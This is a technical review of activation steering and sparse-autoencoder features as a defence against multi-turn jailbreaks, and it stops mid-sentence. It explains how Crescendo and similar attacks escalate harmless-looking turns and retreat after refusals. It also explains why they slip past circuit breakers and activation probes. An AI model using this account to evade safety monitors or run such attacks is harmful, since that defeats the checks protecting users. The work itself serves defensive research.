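# Steering a language model's internal features to resist multi-turn jailbreaks, and the cost to its performance

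## Refusal, jailbreaks and steering: the basic ideas

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes how the model behaves by altering some of these numbers as it generates text, without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. Researchers have used steering to shift the sentiment of a model's writing and, in one case, to turn a model's answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Safety researchers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, including those an attacker has spread over several messages so that no single message looks dangerous.

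In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made a small model refuse unsafe requests far more often by holding one internal feature at a high value. The same change made the model refuse more harmless requests and get more ordinary questions wrong. Whether steering is practical depends on how large these side effects are and how far better methods can reduce them.

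### Refusal and jailbreaks

Developers teach a language model to refuse in the later stages of training. They first pre-train it on internet text, which gives the model its general abilities, some of them harmful. They then fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on that prediction. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), fine-tuning and RLHF can curb harmful output, but attackers can later try to recover the harmful abilities.

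A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around such restrictions through prompts alone. According to NIST, hand-written jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses. Some pit the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language.

Attacks also differ in how much of the exchange the model sees. A single-turn attack is one message and one reply. A multi-query attack makes many separate tries, each in a fresh conversation. In PAIR, a well-known example, an attacking language model rewrites its prompt after each failure. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allowed PAIR five tries, and the target model never saw the earlier ones. Plain repetition can work too, because models choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) put each of 50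 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 tries.

In a multi-turn attack the tries are no longer separate. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the attacker's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ is the whole conversation before it, the model's own replies included. In a multi-query attack $H$ is empty at the start of every try. In a multi-turn attack it grows, and the attacker uses it: early messages set up a harmless frame, and later ones lean on what the model has already accepted. Crescendo, the attack that recurs most in work on steering, escalates in this way from innocent questions. The experiments in *MultiBreak* (2026) bear out the point that prompts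 which look benign alone can become effective attacks inside a conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, therefore treat multi-turn jailbreaks as a different kind of threat from repeating or rewording one request. In their controlled tests, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the conversation than on its length or the number of queries.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge (normally another language model) scores as having obtained the harmful answer. It depends heavily on the kind of attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024), people talking to defended models over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single-turn attacks on the same defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. Real attacks also combine multiple turns with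 retries, since someone whose conversation fails can start another. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the number of turns and the number of retries separately, because a high success rate may otherwise only show that the attacker had more of them.

### Activations and directions

Current language models are nearly all transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Phi-3 Mini, the small Microsoft model that O'Brien and colleagues steered, has 32. The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is simply a sum,

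$$x_\ell = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_\ell,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $f_i$ is what layer $i$ added. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a change in an early layer can affect everything downstream.

An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. In Phi-3 Mini, it holds 3,072 numbers. It also reflects earlier tokens, because the attention part of each layer copies information from their streams into the current token's stream. The activations for an innocent-looking last message can carry traces of everything before it, which is why they interest people defending against multi-turn attacks.

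The individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. A classic example is in older word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". An activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a mountain such as the Matterhorn, whose activation could lie far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak".

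If $v$ is a vector of length one, the dot product $x \cdot v$ measures how far the activation $x$ lies along $v$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$, where the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, raises this dot product by exactly $\alpha$ and leaves the component of $x$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If $v$ represents refusal, adding it should make the model more likely to refuse.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept or a behaviour. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that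 hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a feature is a direction has a clear meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

How a feature is defined can greatly affect how well a linear test detects it. Researchers used such a test to try to read the state of the board from the activations of a model that had learned the board game Othello. The test was 62–75% accurate when discs were labeled black or white, and 99% accurate when they were labeled "mine" or "yours".

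Lee and colleagues list evidence of a direction for refusal, among other concepts, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. The mathematical results that connect reading a concept with changing it cover only a model's last layer. People mostly steer well before that layer, and O'Brien and colleagues steered after the sixth, so the case for steering rests on experiments.

### Sparse autoencoders

A space of 3,072 dimensions has only 3,072 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Models appear to use these extra directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes the concepts overlap a little. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, suggest this overlap is one reason why defences damage unrelated abilities, since steering one behaviour also changes others.

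A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the concepts apart. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands and then rebuilds the activation from them. The version that O'Brien and colleagues use follows Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature values $z$:

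$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the residual stream. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE as picking $k$ vectors from a stock of $n$ and adding them up with weights. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Earlier SAEs, instead of fixing $k$, used a penalty to push feature values towards zero, which also shrank values that should have stayed large.

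For Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues chose $n = 24{,}576$ features, eight for every number in the activation, and $k = 32$, so 32 features are active at any one token and the rest are zero. They trained the SAE on about two billion tokens, mostly general web text with some chat logs and jailbreak prompts.

A larger $k$ makes the rebuilt activation more accurate, but as $k$ nears the size of the activation, the task becomes trivial and the features may not mean anything. A larger $n$ leaves room for finer distinctions. The Phi-3 Mini SAE is small compared with the one Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on GPT-4, which has 16 million features. Even with that SAE, when they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. People who steer with SAEs can make up for this loss by computing the error $x - \hat{x}$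 and adding it back after their edit.

An SAE's features are also unlabeled. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers have to find out afterwards which of the 24,576 features, if any, relate to refusal.

### Where steering stands among the defences

Safety training changes the model's weights. It needs data and computing time, and developers must train the model again if they want a different balance. A system prompt puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's in the text the model reads. This takes almost no data or computing time, but a jailbreak can override the instructions, which reach the model through the same channel as the attacker's messages. Input and output classifiers are separate systems that read the request or the answer and can stop the exchange without changing the model. NIST warns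 that attackers can fool classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail in the same cases as the model it guards.

Steering changes the model's activations, and an operator can strengthen it, weaken it or switch it off between replies. One common form, clamping, sets a single SAE feature to a fixed value at every token. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so the company that runs a model can do it, as can anyone using a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who only sends and receives text cannot. Operators can also combine steering with the other defences, for example by using a classifier to determine when to steer.

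Multi-turn attacks are a further challenge for all of these defences, because a filter that reads one message at a time cannot catch an intent that no single message reveals. Li and colleagues sort defences by whether they observe the current turn, the whole session, or several sessions together.

### Two errors, and the tests that count them

A model can err by complying with an unsafe request or by refusing a safe one, which is called over-refusal. If a test counted only the first error, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

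Before steering Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues found that it failed to refuse about 42% of unsafe prompts on the WildGuard test and refused 6% of safe ones. Adding a system prompt that urged responsible behaviour cut failures on unsafe prompts to about 30% but raised refusals of safe prompts to 18%, a trade-off that also occurs with steering.

Steering can also lower the quality of answers unrelated to refusal, so researchers add tests of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues use six of the eight tests below, and Assogba and colleagues use StrongREJECT, MMLU and IFEval.

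| Test | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Safe and unsafe prompts in many categories of harm, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical cases | Both refusal errors |
| XSTest | Plainly unsafe prompts, and safe ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process | Both refusal errors, over-refusal above all |
| HarmBench | A catalogue of harmful behaviours for an attacker to aim at; multi-turn studies often use a subset of 159 | Attack success rate |
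| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, with automatic graders that agree closely with human raters | How far a jailbreak succeeded |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Knowledge and reasoning |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems | Step-by-step reasoning |
| TruthfulQA | Questions in 38 categories that invite popular misconceptions | Truthfulness |
| IFEval | Instructions to carry out | General instruction-following |

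MMLU offers four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a steered model that falls near that level has lost nearly all the ability the test can detect. HarmBench specifies the attacker's goals but not the method, so the same 159 behaviours can be tested with a single message or a long conversation. Two HarmBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from comparable attacks.

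## What a multi-turn attack does to a model's internal state

A steering defence has to work on the activations an attack produces, so it matters how a long, harmless-looking conversation changes them. Most of the direct evidence comes from one attack, Crescendo, and one small model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### How Crescendo works

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced a multi-turn attack called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a subject related to the goal. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers back to the model's last reply, so the attacker rarely has to name the goal. If the model refuses, the attacker replaces the refused message with a reworded one, or starts again if the chat interface does not allow editing. The model therefore reads a history in which it has answered every question.

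A second language model can run the whole attack. Across 50 harmful tasks, Crescendo with GPT-4 as the attacker succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 and 82.6% of those with Gemini Pro. With ten tries at each task, it succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks against GPT-4 and on all of them against Gemini Pro.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested which parts of a conversation matter. They used a three-message attack to make Llama 2 70B write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured success as the probability that the reply began with "Sure", which usually signals compliance. The last message had a 99.9% chance of success after both earlier exchanges, but only 17.3% when the first exchange was left out. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1%, even with the full history. In this example, the attack needed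 both the history and a final message with nothing alarming in it.

They then added the model's previous reply to the context one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose as the text grew, and it still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. The effect seems to come from the accumulated text as a whole, though this test covered only one conversation with one model.

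Another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, approaches the goal through people, books or movements connected with it (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*). In GOAT, an attacking model picks from seven known jailbreak techniques as the conversation develops (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*).

### Circuit breakers

Crescendo is a hard test for circuit breakers, a defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers change the model's weights, so they are not a form of steering. But like much of the work on steering, they rely on the assumption that harmful output has a recognisable pattern in the activations.

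Zou and colleagues fine-tune the model on two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set holds harmful answers, and the retain set holds ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Training minimizes

$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(a(x_s),\, a'(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert a(x_r) - a'(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

where $a$ is the original model's activation, $a'$ is the activation in the model under training, $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text from the retain set. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the first term stops pushing once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The second term penalizes any change on harmless text. The coefficients $c_s$ and $c_r$ start with all the weight on the first term and end with the two in balance. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its activations no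 longer support that answer, and it often produces gibberish.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which Zou and colleagues had used in training. Scores on ability tests fell by less than 1%, but refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later reached a 100% attack success rate by directly optimizing the vectors that represent the input tokens, which requires access to the model's internals that an attacker in a chat window does not have. Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations.

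Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested multi-turn attacks in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They chose ten harmful goals that the original Llama model and its circuit-breaker version both refuse to carry out when asked directly. They ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks per goal on each model, with up to ten turns and ten retreats each. A judging model scored 64.2% of the attacks on the original model as successful, and 54.2% of those on the circuit-breaker version. Circuit breakers reduced Crescendo's successes by less than a sixth, compared with about nine tenths in the single-turn tests.

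The 54.2% and 3.8% come from different requests and different judges, so the gap between them is approximate. Success against the circuit-breaker model also varied widely by goal, from 7.1% to 94.4%. If all 20 runs had counted, the published rates would be multiples of 5%, but most are not, so some runs apparently went unscored. The judging model's verdicts did not always match the researchers' definition of success.

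Human attackers had already found a similar weakness. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tried to obtain 240 HarmBench behaviours from defended versions of the same Llama model. Against circuit breakers, they obtained 51.7% of the behaviours, while six automated single-turn attacks obtained 8.3% between them. The human success rates of over 70% mentioned earlier were against three other defences. Of all the human attackers' successes, 91.62% took more than one turn.

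The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra turns. Up to three people worked on each behaviour, with 30 minutes each, and they could also adjust how random the model's replies were. Some of their tactics, such as disguising harmful words, have little to do with conversation length. Several attackers reported that the circuit-breaker model broke down at particular words, and one found that this could happen even with harmless medical questions. If the defence reacts largely to vocabulary, mild wording could also get past it in a single message.

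### The same answer, read with more history

To find out why Crescendo gets past circuit breakers, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations in depth. They carried out these attacks by hand so they could check that each met their definition of success. The attacks worked on both versions of the model.

In each conversation they kept the final harmful answer $r_n$ fixed and changed only how much of the conversation came before it. With the $k$ most recent exchanges included, the input is

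$$x_k = (q_{n-k+1},\, r_{n-k+1},\, \dots,\, q_n,\, r_n),$$

with $q$ for the attacker's messages and $r$ for the model's replies, as before. At $k=1$ the model processes only the last message and the answer, and at $k=n$ it processes the entire conversation. The words of the answer are the same every time, so any change in their activations must come from the history.

A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, then labelled each token of the answer as harmful or benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one probe for each version of the model on 2,400 exchanges from the circuit-breaker set and 2,400 from the retain set, each a single message and its answer. On single-turn examples held back from training, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% accurate for the circuit-breaker version.

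Zou and colleagues had already tried a probe of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, as a standalone defence. It stopped the model as soon as it flagged any token of the answer. Across five single-turn conditions, it cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.6% to 6.8%.

In the Crescendo conversations, the probes tended to label fewer tokens of the answer as harmful as the history grew. The drop was usually steepest between $k=1$ and $k=2$. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which the harmful training examples may not have covered well. With the whole conversation included, the answer's activations were closer to those for benign text than to those for harmful text in both versions of the model.

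Bullwinkel and colleagues then changed the context in three other ways:

- **A direct request.** They replaced the conversation with a plain statement of the attacker's goal. The probes consistently labelled many more tokens of the same answer as harmful.
- **A single prompt.** They put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message. The probe results were nearly identical to those for the normal conversation. The circuit-breaker model also still complied in four of the five cases.
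- **Masked replies.** They blocked the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations the share of harmful tokens rose, and in others it changed much less.

The single-prompt result means that dividing the text into turns makes little difference once the text is in the model's context. The turns let the attacker get the model to write its half of that text. The masked replies suggest that the model's own words sometimes help make the answer look benign, while in other conversations the attacker's messages account for most of this effect.

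Bullwinkel and colleagues propose an explanation of Crescendo based on these results. No single message contains anything openly harmful, so at each turn the activations stay in a region that the model associates with benign text, and the model complies. By the last turn, the context contains everything needed for the harmful answer, but the activations for that answer still resemble those for benign text.

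### How well the explanation holds up

This finding rests on only five conversations, all of them successful attacks. Without failed attacks for comparison, the study cannot show whether benign-looking activations distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

The probes may also be unreliable on multi-turn input. They were trained only on single exchanges, and the Crescendo input has that form only at $k=1$. The steepest drop comes at $k=2$, where the input stops resembling the training data. The single-prompt test partly addresses this problem, because a conversation pasted into one message is formally a single exchange, and the results barely changed. But the pasted message is as long as the conversation, so length could still affect the probes' output. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness. The probes' high accuracy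 doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on the same short, single-turn data.

Other work gives reason to take the objection seriously. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones, and that training on long inputs to get similar results costs over ten times as much. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), detection also got worse as the preceding context grew, though the longer sessions differed in content too. Length may affect the model as well as the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that longer preceding reasoning weakened a refusal signal on harmful requests but hardly changed it on harmless ones. But in *When Refusals Fail* (2025), refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the length and type of context, and rose for some models.

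A useful control would place the same harmful answer after a long, harmless conversation on an unrelated subject. If the probes flagged fewer tokens there too, the length of the conversation would be the more likely cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) provides evidence that does not depend on their probes. It measured how far Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations lay along the refusal direction, which is the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones. At the last layer, the value was 2.35 for a direct harmful request. Under STAR, the multi-turn attack that the paper studies, it fell to 0.13 after one turn, 0.08 after two and just below zero after three. Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation would predict this kind of decline. But under ActorAttack and another multi-turn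 attack, X-Teaming, the value stayed well above zero even in the strongest attacks, so a multi-turn attack can be effective without erasing the refusal signal.

A harmless history is not enough to hide an openly harmful request, either. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a detector that reads the activation at the end of the prompt. It flagged 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% when a harmless question on a related topic and its answer came first. The history was only one exchange long, but the result fits the swear-word experiment, in which naming the word undid the attack.

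The timing of the signal also seems to depend on the attack. In the jailbreaks that *TrajGuard* (2026) examined, activations often looked benign at the end of the prompt, then drifted into the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo conversations, most of the answer looked benign. A detector that monitors activations during the answer would have a good chance of catching the jailbreaks in *TrajGuard*, but a worse chance of catching Crescendo.

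Behavioural tests show that models become less safe as hostile conversations go on, but they give less evidence about why. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all responses were safe at the start, but about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. In much longer conversations, the user's messages later became safer, but the model's replies did not recover to match. This suggests that the conversation history influenced the replies, because they should have recovered if only the latest message mattered. The paper does not claim that the history was the only cause.

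*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns in English and Chinese. Judging models score the safety of every reply from 1 to 10. For one strategy, in which the attacker builds a false argument, scores went up and down over the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth. Two other strategies are closer to Crescendo. In one, the attacker gradually changes the topic, and in the other, the attacker hides the aim with neutral descriptions and pronouns. Both had little effect on the four strong models compared in the paper.

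That is only weak evidence against Crescendo's method, because every model in the test received the same prewritten history. The attacker could not build on the tested model's own replies or retreat after a refusal, both of which are central to Crescendo. The falling scores are also hard to interpret because attackers often save the most harmful request for late in the conversation. Later replies may therefore score worse simply because the requests are more harmful.

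The evidence supports the claim that detectors built from single-turn examples can give a much weaker signal when an attacker reaches a harmful answer through mild messages. This is narrower than what Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. It is still unclear whether the model represents that answer as harmless or the detectors misread a signal that is still there.

### Why this matters for steering

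Conditional steering depends on such a detector. If $s(x)$ is the detector's score for an activation $x$, and $\tau$ is the score at which steering switches on, the defence computes

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the direction that promotes refusal and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If an attack keeps the score below $\tau$ throughout, then $x' = x$ and the defended model behaves exactly like the undefended one.

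How often this would happen depends partly on the rule for triggering the detector. Zou and colleagues' probe stops the model at a single flagged token, so it might still catch an answer in which most tokens look benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the share of flagged tokens, so we can't tell from their results how often stopping at a single flagged token would have worked. A detector that reads only the latest prompt has less evidence to use, because a Crescendo prompt contains little that is openly harmful.

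The right fix also depends on which of the two readings of the probe experiment is correct. If the detectors fail because they learned from short, single-turn text, training them on whole conversations should help. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which addresses privacy attacks, instead tracks how activations change from turn to turn. But if the model does represent the answer as benign, any detector has less to find.

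Steering at every token doesn't require detecting an attack, because it adds $\alpha v$ or clamps a refusal feature in every conversation. It still doesn't guarantee a refusal. Adding $\alpha v$ always raises the activation's position along $v$ by the same amount, so if an attack has already pushed that position down, the model ends up further from refusing than it would after a direct request. A strength that works in single-turn tests may therefore be too weak late in a Crescendo attack. Clamping does not depend on the feature's starting value, but the conversation still affects the rest of the activation. Both methods also act on every harmless conversation, which causes the over-refusal and lost accuracy.

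## Finding the features that control refusal

To steer a model towards refusal, researchers need a direction or a set of SAE features to steer with. They find these by comparing the model's activations on different prompts. Some compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and others compare a request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. What they find depends heavily on the comparison, and also on the rule they use to choose among the candidates.

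### Difference-in-means

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the simplest comparison. They ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the activation for each at a given layer and token position. The candidate direction is the average for the harmful set $H$ minus the average for the harmless set $B$:

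$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead groups prompts by whether the model refused them, which fits the name "refusal direction" better. The two versions agree if the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. They come apart on jailbreaks that work and on safe requests that the model wrongly refuses.

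Suppose activations held two numbers instead of thousands. Two refused requests have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two answered requests have (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is $r = (3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The refused average lies 7.8 along this direction and the answered average 2.8. A new harmless request at (2, 1) lies 2.0 along it. Adding $5\hat r$ moves the request to (5, 5), which lies 7.0 along the direction, close to the refused average. Subtracting $2\hat r$ from the original activation instead gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction. Removing an activation's whole component along a direction is called ablation.

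Any consistent difference between the two prompt sets ends up in the direction $r$, whether or not it relates to refusal. If the second number tracked whether a request mentions weapons, and only the refused requests mentioned them, then the larger part of $r$ would represent weapons. Large and varied prompt sets make such accidental differences less likely.

For this reason researchers also test the candidates on the running model. The calculation gives one vector for every combination of layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each type to choose among them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) adopted their test, which ablates each candidate in turn and keeps the one that lowers a refusal score the most. The score compares the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", with the probability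 of any other opening.

Arditi and colleagues did this for 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, ablating the chosen direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

### Searching a single refusal

O'Brien and colleagues used a single prompt instead of the two sets. They gave Phi-3 Mini a plainly unsafe request, about making a homemade weapon, and recorded which SAE features were active while it refused. They found 52 features active on at least two tokens of the reply. They clamped each of these to 12, left all other features alone, and ran the steered model on a random sample of 250 WildGuard prompts. They chose 12 because in earlier trials the model's output had mostly begun to change at values above 10.

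Some of the results, with the gap calculated from unrounded rates:

| Feature clamped to 12 | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22373 | 97% | 65% | 32 |
| 20528 | 84% | 18% | 67 |
| 10220 | 71% | 14% | 57 |
| 11860 | 58% | 28% | 30 |
| None | 58% | 6% | 52 |
| 216 | 34% | 30% | 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main experiments because it raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most. That criterion ignores refusals of safe prompts, so a model that refused everything would score highest. Steering with feature 22373 made Phi-3 Mini worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, as measured by the gap between its refusal rates on the two, while feature 20528 made it better. Only four of the 52 features clearly widened the gap.

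The gap weights both errors equally, but an operator might reasonably care more about harmful answers than wrong refusals. Compared with feature 20528, feature 22373 stops 13 more of every 100 unsafe requests but wrongly refuses 47 more of every 100 safe ones. If safe and unsafe requests were equally common, feature 22373 would be the better choice only if a harmful answer were at least 3.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If 1% of requests were unsafe, a harmful answer would have to be about 360 times as bad.

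The ranking was the same on the full WildGuard test, where the gap was 60 points for feature 20528, 28 for feature 22373 and 52 without steering. Lowering the clamp on 22373 to 10 raised its gap only to 50. But on XSTest both features did worse than no steering, with gaps of 60 and 48 points compared with 69. The safe prompts in XSTest contain alarming words, so even the better feature may respond partly to vocabulary.

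Clamping feature 20528 also reduced accuracy on general tests less than clamping 22373 to the same value, so some of the accuracy loss in the paper's main results comes from the selection rule. It is unknown how much better 20528 would do against multi-turn attacks, because O'Brien and colleagues report Crescendo results only for 22373. They also used the same clamp value, 12, for every feature in their search, although that value may be extreme for one feature and mild for another.

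### Why an active feature need not cause refusal

All 52 features were active during a real refusal, but clamping 39 of them slightly or substantially reduced refusals of unsafe prompts. Clamping another four raised the refusal rate by only about half a point, which could easily be chance in a sample of 250. Two of those four, 7866 and 13829, are among the features that O'Brien and colleagues list as mediating refusal. Clamping feature 216 had the worst effect, cutting refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34%. This feature makes Phi-3 Mini bring up Western philosophy whatever the question.

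A feature can be active during a refusal because it represents the subject of the request or the polite tone of the reply. It can also be active as a result of the refusal. Once the model has written an apology, some features will be active on the following tokens because they represent that apology, even though they did not help produce it.

Clamping a feature to a high value shows whether it can produce refusals, but not whether the model normally relies on it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that a feature mediates a behaviour if changing the feature reliably changes the behaviour, even if other features can do the same. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues ran the opposite test on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT, searching for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. They searched for sets because either of two features may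 be enough to cause a refusal, in which case removing only one would not prevent it.

Reading a feature's description can't replace these tests. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. Only one feature in each group had a steering effect on the prompt they tried.

A search that starts from one refusal can also miss features that matter for other requests. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked for features that trigger refusal, using three borderline prompts that Gemma-2-2b-it normally answers. For one prompt, about a laboratory experiment, it found a feature for infectious disease. Adding this feature made the model refuse, with a response about infectious disease. A search that started from a refusal to explain a homemade weapon would probably miss that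 feature.

### CC-Delta

Assogba and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zurich, looked for the features that a jailbreak changes. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), takes pairs of prompts and needs no answers from the model. Each pair consists of a harmful request and a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word. They put 404 requests into each of five "wrapper" attacks, which surround a request with a fixed template such as a role-play, to make 2,020 pairs.

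The request's tokens are the same in both prompts, but their activations differ, because attention brings in information from the wrapper. CC-Delta finds the request inside the jailbreak, passes the activations at those tokens through an SAE, and ignores the rest of the prompt. For pair $i$, it averages the feature values over the request's $T$ tokens and subtracts:

$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t^{(i)},$$

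where $z$ holds the feature values for the plain request and $\tilde z$ those for the same tokens inside the jailbreak. A positive entry means that the jailbreak weakened the feature.

CC-Delta then discards every feature that differs in more than 95% of the pairs, since a shift that common probably reflects the style of the templates. For each remaining feature, it uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences are consistently in one direction. The test drops differences of zero, ranks the rest by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If four pairs gave +5, +3, +2 and −1, the positive ranks would total 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 out of a possible 10. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 2 of the 16 possible sign patterns would give a total of at least 9, so the p-value is 0.125. With 2,020 pairs, the test can detect much smaller shifts.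 Unlike the standard t-test, it doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve.

The SAEs in the study have between about 65,000 and 131,000 features, so luck becomes a serious problem. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 3,250 of 65,000 features would pass even if the jailbreak affected none of them. CC-Delta therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

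$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. The aim is to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features at or below 5%. CC-Delta runs the test and the correction once for each direction of change and keeps the features that pass in exactly one.

Finally, it ranks the survivors by

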